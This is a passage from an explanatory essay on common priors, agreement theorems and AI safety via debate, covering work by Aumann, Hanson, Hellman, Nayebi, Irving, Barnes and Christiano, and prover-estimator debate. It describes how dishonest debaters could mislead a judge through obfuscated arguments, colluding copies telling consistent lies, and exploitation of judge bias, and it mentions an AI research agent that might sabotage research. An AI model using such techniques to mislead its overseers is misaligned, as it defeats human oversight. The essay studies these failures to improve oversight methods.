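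In practice, the test is very demanding. Everyone must know that the bet is attractive, know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, considered finite models in which the agents have different priors but rule out the same states. He showed that for any such model and any number of levels, there is another finite model in which the agents share a prior and have the same beliefs, beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to that level. So if an interviewer asked Alice and Bob what each thinks the other thinks, even a thousand levels deep, their answers could not refute a common prior.

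### Hanson's argument from where priors come from

Hanson tried to show that a difference in priors is hard to defend even for one person thinking alone. He began by pointing out that the standard models treat everyone's prior as common knowledge, so nobody in them can be unsure what her prior might have been, or reason about how she came to have it. Real people can do both. A woman might think, for example, that she had an even chance of inheriting her mother's optimism or her father's pessimism, and that her sister had the same chance.

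The argument is easier to follow with Alice's 60% and Bob's 30%, taken as their priors.

1. List the ways the priors might have been handed out. Here there are two, the actual one and the swap, in which Alice has 30% and Bob 60%.
2. Give Alice a pre-prior, a probability distribution that covers both how the priors were handed out and whether the metro overruns. It represents what she would reasonably have believed before she had a prior. Bob has a pre-prior too, and it may differ from hers.
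3. Require Alice's prior to be what she would get by updating her pre-prior on the news of who received which prior. Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality. In symbols, *q*(E | *p*) = *p*(E), where *q* is her pre-prior, E is an event, the *p* after the bar is the whole assignment of priors, and *p*(E) is the probability that her own prior in that assignment gives to E.
4. Apply the condition to both assignments. Given the actual one, Alice's pre-prior must make an overrun 60% likely. Given the swap, it must make an overrun 30% likely.
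5. So Alice must believe that an overrun is twice as likely in the circumstances in which she receives the higher number.

Suppose a genetic lottery decided which of them would be the pessimist about building projects. Alice has no reason to think the lottery had anything to do with the metro, so her pre-prior should make an overrun equally likely whichever of them is the pessimist. The condition then requires 60% to equal 30%, which is impossible. More generally, Hanson shows that two pre-rational people must have the same prior about an event if the event is just as likely when their priors are exchanged.

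Alice can keep her 60% only by claiming a special origin for it. She has to think that her prior varies with the truth, and that once she knows her own prior, she can learn nothing more from Bob's. If Bob keeps his 30%, he has to think the same about himself. That is why Hanson's title refers to origin disputes. In his example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each would have to believe that her own prior would have favoured a finite universe only where a finite universe was more likely, and nothing in Mendel's laws of inheritance supports that belief.

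Hanson's argument is a more careful version of Aumann's thought about genes, which Aumann counted as information. Suppose a person learns that her genes gave her a certain opinion. If those genes have no connection with the subject, she should conclude nothing about it from them, so they can't justify a difference of opinion. We learn about genetics long after we acquire our priors, but Hanson shows that the argument still works when everyone conditions on such background knowledge.

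The main objection is to pre-rationality itself. Alice never held the beliefs in her pre-prior, and Hanson describes them as counterfactual. If her reasoning starts from her prior, she must also use that prior to judge theories about genes and upbringing, and it isn't obvious why imaginary earlier beliefs should overrule it. Gul's complaint about a fictional prior stage applies to the pre-prior too. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an online commentary on the paper, says the condition treats the details of an agent's creation like an update, and calls the argument "not clearly right".

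Accepting the condition doesn't determine what someone should believe. If Alice decides that the lottery was irrelevant, she would need to assign the same probability whichever way it had gone, but that probability could be 30%, 60% or something else.

I think the objection shows that pre-rationality isn't a law of logic, but it leaves Alice in an uncomfortable position.

She has the same evidence as Bob but a different opinion, and she can't say why her starting point should be better. Hanson mentions a person who learns that an experimenter physically adjusted her brain to make her believe that fleas sing. Few of us would say she may keep believing it because it is her prior. The origins of two copies of one model are about as symmetrical as those of any two agents could be.

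### Priors that are nearly common

Hellman found that Aumann's result fails gradually as priors move apart, which matters if agents can't be expected to share a prior exactly. He defines a prior distance, which for two agents is based on the closest pair of priors that could have produced their present beliefs. It is the sum of the absolute differences between those two priors over all the states, divided by two. Before anyone hears the result, Alice's and Bob's priors differ by 0.3 for an overrun and 0.3 for no overrun, so the distance is 0.3.

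Hellman proved that if two agents' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities differ by no more than the prior distance. Alice and Bob differ by exactly that much. Two agents with a prior distance of 0.02 could knowingly disagree by at most two percentage points. Betting has a similar limit. At a prior distance of one in a billion, it could be common knowledge that each agent expects to gain a dollar from a bet only if around a billion dollars were at stake.

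New information never increases the prior distance. Hellman also showed that after enough new information a common prior must exist, however far apart the agents began, provided they initially rule out none of the states they consider possible. For two agents, the number of steps needed is at most the number of states, minus the total number of cells in their two partitions, plus one. Alice and Bob start with two states and one cell each, so they need only one step, in which Alice hears how the project turned out. That step gave them a common prior because Alice, knowing the outcome, no longer needed a prior of her own, even though neither had persuaded the other about where to start.

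Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, asked how often beliefs would fit a common prior if nothing forced them to. If Alice and Bob have no private information about an event, they share a prior only when they give it the same probability. In a square of all possible pairs of probabilities, these pairs form the diagonal, and almost every point lies off it. If Alice instead knows the outcome, any probability Bob holds can serve as a common prior. Hellman and Samet proved that every finite case is like one of these two. Either all possible beliefs fit a common prior, or those that do are as sparse as the diagonal. Harsanyi's own models, apart from trivial ones, are of the sparse kind. A common prior can still be likely in a sparse case, since two people who took their odds from the same almanac would always share one.

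*Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* weakens the premise in a different way, by requiring equal probabilities given equal information only for the smallest event that both agents might have been informed of. The agents must also be certain of their own beliefs, and whatever they are certain of must count as part of their information. Under these conditions, they can't be commonly certain that they disagree.

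An example in the paper shows why the requirement about certainty is needed. Alice and Bob both start sure that the state is d, but it is b. Alice learns that it is b or c and becomes sure of b. Bob learns that it is a, b or c and becomes sure of c. They are now commonly certain that she gives b a probability of 1 and he gives it 0. They had the same prior, but it gave a probability of 0 to what each of them learned, so it didn't determine what they should believe afterwards.

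The weaker premise doesn't help in the metro example. When neither side has private information, the smallest event they share is the whole set of states, so the condition requires Alice's 60% to equal Bob's 30%.

### A track record in place of a prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) drops the common prior and requires a good record of predictions instead. In its main example, a doctor and a machine learning model discuss a new patient each day. The model has learned from more patients, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. They take turns stating a probability until their numbers are within ε of each other. Both then learn the truth before the next day begins.

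Collina and colleagues require each party to meet a condition they call conversation calibration. If the model meets it, the patient turns out to have the illness on 70% of the days on which the doctor says 40% and the model answers 70% in a given round. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every round, and for the doctor's answers to the model.

Calibration pushes the two towards agreement because each change of mind has to improve the forecast. On the days in the example, moving from 40% to 70% lowers the average squared error by the square of the change, 0.09. A round that leaves the two at least ε apart lowers the error on those days by at least ε². The average squared error is always between 0 and 1, so over enough days, the two come within ε of each other within 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. Aaronson proved the same limit for Bayesians with a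 common prior. The final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones.

The computation is also manageable, unlike Aaronson's simulation of ideal Bayesians. Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to convert any predictive model into one that meets the requirement, regardless of the other party. The parties can also exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, which lowers the limit to 1/(δε) rounds. With ε and δ both at 0.05, that is 400 rounds instead of 8,000.

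The truth is revealed at the end of every day, and this replaces the common prior. Both parties have to match the same record of outcomes, so neither can keep for long a starting point inconsistent with it. The metro line, however, will be built once, and its final cost will be known years after the debate. For a single conversation, Collina and colleagues recover their guarantee only for Bayesians who share a correct prior.

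*Collaborative Prediction* (2025), a follow-up, examines how much of the parties' information their agreement captures. It includes a proof that when two Bayesians with a known prior agree, their prediction is at least as accurate as the best linear function of everything the two have observed.

That is a weaker result than it may sound. In the earlier example of the two random bits, the best linear function is the constant 1/2, the useless answer the agents already agreed on.

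All of this assumes that the parties report what they believe. Collina and colleagues suggest that their framework could explain why language models often converge when they share their answers and revise them, a process also called debate, but they note that the framework relies on good faith. In the kind of debate Irving and colleagues describe, a debater is rewarded for winning, and its speeches aren't forecasts that anyone could check for calibration.

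### Nayebi's framework and the place of debate in it

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats aligning AI systems with people as a problem of reaching agreement. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M tasks. Each task has at most D possible states and a function that scores every state between 0 and 1. Each agent has its own prior over the states. The agents agree when, on every task, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, with probability above 1 − δ.

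Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is proportional to

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

For two agents and one task, this reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²). The first term covers the messages that the agents exchange until their beliefs fit a common prior. Nayebi derives this term from Hellman's result about new information. The second term covers the exchange of opinions that follows, which is like Aaronson's. Aaronson's bound didn't depend on the number of states, but D grows with it, and a task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states.

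Nayebi also proves that, in the worst case, the agents must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, however capable they are. He concludes that people should try to align AI systems with a short list of values, since each added task requires more communication. But his proof gives the agents a uniform common prior, so this lower bound does not come from differences between their priors.

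Those differences do appear in two narrower results in Nayebi (2026), *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. Let ν measure how far apart the priors are, so that for two agents ν is twice Hellman's distance. If the agents' beliefs must not end up much further apart than they began, the bound rises to MN²(ν + log(1/ε)). If the agents first construct a common prior by a particular method, and no message may shift the probabilities too sharply, the bound rises to MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)).

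Nayebi's upper bound needs a further assumption, that the agents have enough private information and that their messages reveal it. Nayebi assumes only that as long as two agents disagree, one of them will soon receive a message that surprises it and lets it rule out some states. This fails in the two-state case. Alice and Bob have no private information, so when she says 60% and he says 30%, neither learns anything about the metro, and they can repeat the numbers forever without ruling out a state. Nayebi's procedure has them continue until a common prior exists, so they never finish.

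In a table comparing his framework with earlier ones, Nayebi lists debate among the methods that need no common prior. In the 2025 version, he explains this classification by treating debate as a case in which two debaters must agree exactly, with no assumption about their priors. This is an odd description because the debaters in Irving and colleagues' setup compete for a judge's verdict, as Nayebi acknowledges in his introduction, and can oppose each other until the debate ends.

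The classification is right in a limited sense. The rules of debate don't refer to the debaters' priors, and a debater who assigns a claim 60% probability can argue against one who assigns it 30%. Without a common prior, it could even be common knowledge that both expect to win. But a method that doesn't require a common prior may still be unable to resolve a difference in priors. If Alice and Bob debate the metro with every document already disclosed, she may finish at 60% and he at 30%, and the judge will still have to choose between railways and software.

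Nayebi observes that debate relies on a correct and unbiased judge. On a question of fact, a judge can be correct by looking up the answer. When the debaters disagree about the reference class, a correct judge would have to start from the right odds, so the assumption about priors now applies to the judge instead of the debaters.

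## AI debate by self-play and why its debaters oppose each other, from 2018

Irving and colleagues hoped that two rivals would reduce a hard question to one small enough for the judge to check.

### The game and how it narrows a dispute

Using the same weights for both debaters keeps them evenly matched. If one were much stronger, it might tell lies that the other couldn't refute. The proposal was modeled on AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. A novice who can't judge one of AlphaZero's moves can let a second copy of the program reply, watch the two play to the end and count the score.

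The proposal rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and his co-authors said only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, they hoped training would reach an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy, and that both would then tell the truth as convincingly as they could.

A debate follows a single line of argument. In the holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The arguments nobody makes still matter, since a strong debater would have made a better one if it existed. Similarly, one game of Go between strong players is evidence about their opening moves, although it leaves out nearly every possible continuation.

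A dispute over how many primes there are below a million can be narrowed to a single number. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500, which is two too many. The judge can't count them. But Alice must also divide that total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and at least one of the two figures must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice divides it in the same way, and they continue. After about 20 steps they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

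To estimate how much a judge could achieve through debate, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They modeled the human judge as an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. With one adviser, this judge can solve problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. Two debaters who play perfectly extend the judge's reach to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

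"AI safety via debate" presents its comparison to complexity theory as an analogy, and the analogy assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice miscounted, so he can't help the judge if he can't count the primes either.

### Why a debater's speech doesn't reveal its opinion

Debaters have opposed payoffs in every version of the game, so they compete for the verdict whatever they believe. They compete even when they give the same answer, which some versions allow.

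Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their answers, so that nobody would be training an agent specifically to deceive. But in their experiments, they made one player honest and the other a liar. They reasoned that if the honest player could beat any liar, an agent trained to play as well as possible would become honest.

The opposition is therefore strategic by construction, and a judge can't infer from it whether the debaters share a prior.

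Assigning each debater a position also prevents the exchange of opinions that leads to agreement in Aumann's setting. In the nine-state example, Bob could rule out state 4 when Alice repeated "1/3", because she would have said something else in that state. A debater prompted to argue for an overrun will do so in every state, so its conclusion gives its opponent no new information to update on.

Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. They expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. It would also bring the debaters closer to Aumann's conditions, since they might learn each other's real estimates. But the judge would still have only the speeches, and each debater would still be rewarded for winning.

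### Cheap talk and checkable evidence

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that don't directly affect the speaker's payoff and that the listener can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a well-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's decision. It shows that in equilibrium the sender reports only which of several ranges her information falls into.

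Suppose a consultant knows how far over budget the metro will run, and every overrun from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand. The city wants a reserve that matches the overrun, but the consultant wants one 10 percentage points higher. If the city believed whatever exact figure she reported, she would add 10 points to the true one, so the city can't believe an exact figure from her.

She can still say whether the overrun is below or above 30%. The city then sets aside 15% or 65%, the middle of the range she names. If the overrun is exactly 30%, she would like a reserve of 40%, which is halfway between the two. Below that overrun she prefers the smaller reserve and above it the larger one, so she has no reason to lie. Any finer report would give her a reason to lie. If she wanted an extra 25 points or more, even the two-way report would fail and the city would learn nothing from her.

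A debater's interests are further from the listener's than the consultant's are, because the debater wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. If certain words made the judge more likely to predict an overrun, the debater arguing for an overrun would use them in every case. A judge who understood this would ignore them. Lecture notes on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare give the related result that a listener whose interests are exactly opposed to the speaker's does no better than if the speaker had babbled.

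Adding a second debater doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose both debaters can say anything, true or false, and the judge responds in a fixed way. Then the debate is a zero-sum game in which the truth affects neither the available moves nor the payoffs. If both sides play their best, each debater's chance of winning is the same whether or not the metro overruns, so the verdict carries no information about the metro. Irving and colleagues make the same point with a coin toss, which two agents can't usefully debate if nobody ever reveals the result.

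Checkable statements change the game because a debater can make some of them only if they are true. For example, it can't show the judge a contract page that doesn't exist. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie.

 In a debate, withholding is risky too, because an opponent with the same documents can reveal whatever the first speaker left out.

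Irving and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels, six in all, to an image classifier that was given nothing else of the picture. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter them. The classifier identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to a particular wrong digit at the start.

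The option to check a claim can be useful even if nobody uses it. In another game, two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. If Alice lied about a pixel's colour, Bob could reveal that pixel and win, so if he left it hidden, he effectively conceded that she was right about the colour. The researchers played the game only informally, but they found it extremely difficult to lie successfully to an opponent who knew the game.

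In the metro debate, the judge can check the surveys and the costs of past projects. On the choice between railways and software, the debaters' claims are again cheap talk, except where records can support the comparison.

A debater could also argue that there are no good grounds for choosing. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission, though debate would be useless if pleading ignorance always won. Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank, and Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that she couldn't offset.

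### Why the judge needs a critic

Two copies of the same model could pool what they know and report a joint opinion. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both were honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty that the judge could apply in advance. The agents could collude by telling consistent lies. Even without collusion, both copies might make the same mistake, and the judge could not detect it from their agreement.

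A debater that is rewarded for finding flaws has a reason to look for them even in an answer it believes. Suppose both copies of the model think a proof is probably correct, and one has to attack it. While searching for an objection, it finds a line that divides by zero. The judge can check that line without knowing what the critic believed at the start.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a formal guarantee of this kind. One player's payoff is the probability that the verifier, which acts as judge, accepts its case, and the other's is one minus that probability. Where a suitable protocol exists, the player arguing for the correct answer can secure the higher expected payoff with a strategy that runs within a set time limit. The definitions don't mention beliefs, but the player must be able to produce the winning argument.

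### Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems in which people served as both debaters and judges. They had introduced rules to stop several dishonest tactics, such as making an ambiguous statement and deciding later what it meant. Their remedy for this tactic in AI debaters was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement, so that the opponent could question the copy later. The copy wouldn't know how the debate had gone since, so it couldn't choose the most convenient meaning.

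They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large composite number that nobody knows how to factor efficiently. The honest debater cites a quick test showing that it has prime factors smaller than itself. The dishonest one picks a number X and claims that no such factors are below X and that none are above it. At least one of these two claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor the number.

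Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this case to fool a judge, because the judge might learn that factoring is much harder than running the test. But for the physics problems, they could construct obfuscated arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones.

The method is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second is true, because logicians treat an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. So exactly one assertion is false, and neither debater knows which.

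The debater can defend each assertion in the same way with a new statement, which makes four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. The honest opponent can truthfully say only that each claim has about a one in a thousand chance of being wrong.

A judge who checks a few of these claims will almost certainly find no mistake, just as she would if the long argument were correct and a dishonest critic insisted that it contained one. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a small claim before she would favour the honest side.

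Both debaters know that F is false, so their disagreement about it is strategic. Neither knows which of the 1,024 claims is false. If they gave up their roles and told each other their sincere probabilities for each claim, they could agree immediately without locating the error.

Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge that comes from patterns in data. Debate is better suited to the first kind. An expert may have good reason to be 90% confident without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. A forecaster who has seen hundreds of projects might have such a reason for comparing the metro with software.

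Barnes and Christiano also had to decide how to score debaters who state probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose number is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead compared the logarithms of the probabilities that the debaters gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so it loses on average.

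With such a score, a debater does best by stating the probability it actually believes. These probabilities could then serve as the sincere reports that Aumann's exchange needs, but someone still has to find out which claims were true in order to compute the score.

### One debater estimates and the other challenges

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responded to the problem by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to give reasonable probabilities and no longer has to find the flaw.

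1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true. Alice receives a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more his estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim.
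4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process with higher stakes. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Bob first gives a claim a 30% probability, and Alice says that this is too low. If his estimates for the subclaims imply 80%, she gains 0.5 times the stake for that round. Bob therefore loses if his estimates are inconsistent, and at the end he loses if he disagrees with the human judgement.

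Suppose Alice offers an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still give no chance to all ten being true. If Alice challenges him on one subclaim, it will probably be true, and Bob will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again, his error shrinks to about one point. She can't earn much by challenging him, because she doesn't know where he is wrong either.

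Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up, and her argument is stable in a sense they define, then she has an honest strategy that guarantees her a minimum average payoff, whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff below what an honest Alice would get, apart from a small error that shrinks as he uses more computation. Together, these guarantees make correct answers the best policy for Alice on nearly all questions, provided Bob responds as well as he can to her strategy.

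Stability limits how much small errors in an argument's subclaims can affect its conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. If 100 of those 400, chosen at random, are flawed, the majority is certain to disappear, even though each of the 400 has only a 25% chance of being flawed. The conclusion is four times as likely to be wrong as each subclaim, so ρ is 4. For a proof with a thousand steps that must all be correct, ρ is 1,000.

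The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. A revision in July 2026 corrected the error by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

An unstable argument loses even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Barnes, commenting on the post that announced the work, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), objected that this leaves her original problem largely unsolved. The difficulty was to accept honest arguments that look as suspicious as dishonest ones, and she had never denied that a judge could avoid being fooled by rejecting everything suspicious.

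The guarantees also give little indication of how easily training would find a good Bob. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step, and with ten subclaims that factor is about a billion. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that uses the true answers at every stage, so nobody could run it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that training didn't produce truthful play in a small test with a model of about a billion parameters.

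### What happens to a dispute over priors

The guarantees for prover-estimator debate don't require a common prior. The probabilities given by Bob, the estimator, reflect what he can't work out with limited computation, and the protocol treats every subclaim as having a correct answer. Human judgement determines the correct answers to the subclaims at the bottom of the argument.

Suppose the metro debate comes down to whether the line is more like a railway than a software project. Bob gives this a probability of 30%, Alice says his number is too low, and the judge decides that it is more like a railway. Bob loses 0.7 times the final stake, however reasonable his 30% was. If he faces many such questions in training, he will do better by learning to predict the judge. The protocol resolves the dispute by adopting the judge's view, without giving either debater a reason to think that view is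 correct.

The stability condition doesn't prevent this. If the conclusion depends entirely on the choice between railways and software, an error of ε in that one subclaim produces an error of ε in the conclusion. So ρ is 1, and the argument counts as very stable.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, state what a developer would have to assume about the judge. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They conclude that current techniques don't yet make the argument strong.

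In the sketch by Buhl and her co-authors, a model simulates human judges. Neither people's judgements nor the model's imitation of them can have large systematic errors. Buhl and her co-authors worry only about systematic errors because they expect random ones to cancel out during training. For example, errors might cancel if some judges leaned towards railways and others equally towards software, but if nearly all leaned towards railways, more training would only teach the debaters to rely on that bias.

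A more thorough debate wouldn't remove the lean either. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and has judges rule on every branch. Debate is supposed to reach the same result with far less work. If the judges favour railways wherever the question comes up, the result of the imaginary process will favour railways too.

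The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements, but choosing a reference class can be difficult even when everyone just wants an accurate forecast. Developers could test judges on problems with known answers, such as mathematics, though Buhl and colleagues warn that the results might not carry over to other subjects. They also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. In the metro debate, each copy would then have a reason to block the question of which reference class to use whenever it expected the judge to side with its opponent, even if the judge was unbiased.

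## How far the judge's prior decides a debate, in theory

A judge who follows Bayes' rule starts the metro debate with a prior for the claim that the line will overrun by more than half. She updates on whatever the debate establishes, and says yes if her posterior is above one half. This ideal judge's verdict can depend on her prior even though she makes no mistakes. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have measured how much priors affect real judges.

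### One body of evidence, two verdicts

Suppose that 10% of comparable railways and 40% of comparable software projects overran by more than half. The debaters agree that the surveys and contracts, taken together, are three times as likely if a large overrun is coming as if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3.

A judge who thinks of the metro as a software project starts at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The evidence raises her odds to 2 to 1, which is 67%, and she says yes. A judge who thinks of it as a railway starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The same evidence raises her odds to 1 to 3, which is 25%, and she says no.

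Suppose the two debaters share a prior of 15%. After the same update, each privately puts the probability at about 35%. The debater arguing for an overrun wins in front of the software-minded judge, although both debaters think an overrun unlikely and neither has lied or hidden a document.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a prior of 25% to even odds, because it multiplies odds of 1 to 3 by 3. A judge who sees this evidence therefore says yes only if her prior is above 25%. Without it, she says yes only if her prior is above 50%, so the evidence changes the verdict only for judges who start between 25% and 50%. For a likelihood ratio of L, the threshold is 1/(1 + L).

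The prior matters less when the evidence is stronger. Four independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 81. The turning point then falls to a prior of about 1.2%, and both judges say yes.

| | Prior | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who thinks of software | 40% | 67% | 98% |
| Judge who thinks of railways | 10% | 25% | 90% |
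| Each debater | 15% | 35% | 93% |

The pieces have to be independent. If four consultants relied on the same soil samples, their reports together might be worth little more than one.

### What rivals bring into the open

A judge can get facts from a single interested party by being suspicious. Suppose a builder has a soil report for each of ten tunnel sections and shows the judge only seven. If the judge knows that ten reports exist and that the builder wants approval, she will assume the worst about the other three. The builder then gains by showing any report that is better than she assumes. A judge who doesn't know about the missing reports will take the seven at face value.

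Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competition between interested parties reveals all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competition, and that competition is generally not enough for one who lacks those advantages. But if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill. In the soil example, a rival with the same ten reports would show her the three bad ones.

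This is encouraging for debate, but a rival replaces only prior knowledge of the facts. In the metro debate, both judges have seen every document, so a rival has nothing left to reveal, yet the judges still reach opposite verdicts.

Adding an opponent can even leave the judge less informed. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) considers speakers who can withhold information but can't falsify it. If disclosure is costly, each speaker has less reason to disclose when another speaker is likely to correct the judge anyway. Both then disclose less, and the judge may learn less from two opposed speakers than from one. If concealment is costly instead, for example because regulators fine companies for it, a second speaker leads the first to disclose more. A word limit in a debate works a little like a disclosure cost, since a debater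 who uses words on one fact has fewer left for others.

### Persuading someone who starts elsewhere

The two judges start with odds of 2 to 3 and 1 to 9, which differ by a factor of six. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves the odds to 2 to 1 and 1 to 3. If the ratio is instead 81, they move to 54 to 1 and 9 to 1. In both cases they still differ by a factor of six.

*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) proves a general version of this. In its model, a sender chooses a test and a receiver acts on the result. The two have different priors and know it, but they agree on how probable each result would be in each state of the world. Anyone who knows both priors and one person's posterior can calculate the other's posterior without knowing what the test was. So if two people agree on what the evidence means, their odds will still differ by the same factor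 after any evidence short of proof.

The gap between the judges first grows from 30 to 42 percentage points and then shrinks to 8. Kartik and colleagues note that a particular result can widen a disagreement in this way. But they prove that, for a yes-or-no question, both people expect evidence to narrow their disagreement on average, and each expects it to move the other's belief towards her own prior.

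Suppose a new survey will raise a warning with probability 60% if a large overrun is coming and 20% if it isn't. A warning would raise the software-minded judge's probability of a large overrun from 40% to 67%, and no warning would lower it to 25%. She gives a warning a 36% chance, so her expected posterior is 40%, the same as her prior. The railway-minded judge, who starts at 10%, gives a warning only a 24% chance. She therefore expects the software-minded judge to end up at 35% on average, while the software-minded judge expects her to end up at about 12% on average.

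The debaters, at 15%, also expect the survey to lower the software-minded judge's probability on average. But if there is no other evidence, the debater arguing for an overrun should want the survey anyway. The judge will otherwise stay at 40% and say no, and the debater thinks there is a 26% chance that the survey will give a warning, which would win the debate.

A person can also exploit a difference in priors by choosing what to investigate. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, while the bureaucrat gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects, which is 1.7. The politician expects only 1.1, so she thinks a test that revealed the exact benefit would discourage him.

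She does better with a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, he concludes that the benefit is probably 2, and his effort rises to 1.83. She puts the chance of this second result at 90%, while he puts it at 60%. By choosing what the test reveals, without falsifying the result, she raises the average effort she expects from him to 1.8.

Alonso and Câmara show that such a test exists for almost every pair of priors if there are at least three possible states and the receiver's action equals the value he expects. The sender can usually benefit even if she wants whatever is worst for the receiver. Their model has only one sender. In a debate, an opponent could undo the test's effect by asking whether the benefit is 1 or 2.

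### When evidence keeps coming

If two people's odds differ by a fixed factor, the difference matters less as both become more certain. A judge who starts at 10% needs three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, before she says yes, and one who starts at 1% needs five. A judge who starts at zero will never say yes, because zero odds multiplied by anything are still zero.

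David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a far more general result in 1962. In their setting, Alice and Bob have different priors and watch the same endless stream of data, which can follow any pattern. According to QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, if Bob gives some probability to everything Alice considers possible, Alice can be certain that their forecasts of all future data will converge. If Alice also gives some probability to everything Bob considers possible, Bob can be certain of it too.

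Economists have often defended the common prior assumption by arguing that this kind of learning should lead people with a long shared experience to behave roughly as if they had started with the same prior. But the city needs a verdict before the line's own costs come in. The theorem is also about forecasts of the data, and two people can agree on those while disagreeing about what the data imply.

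### When people read the evidence differently

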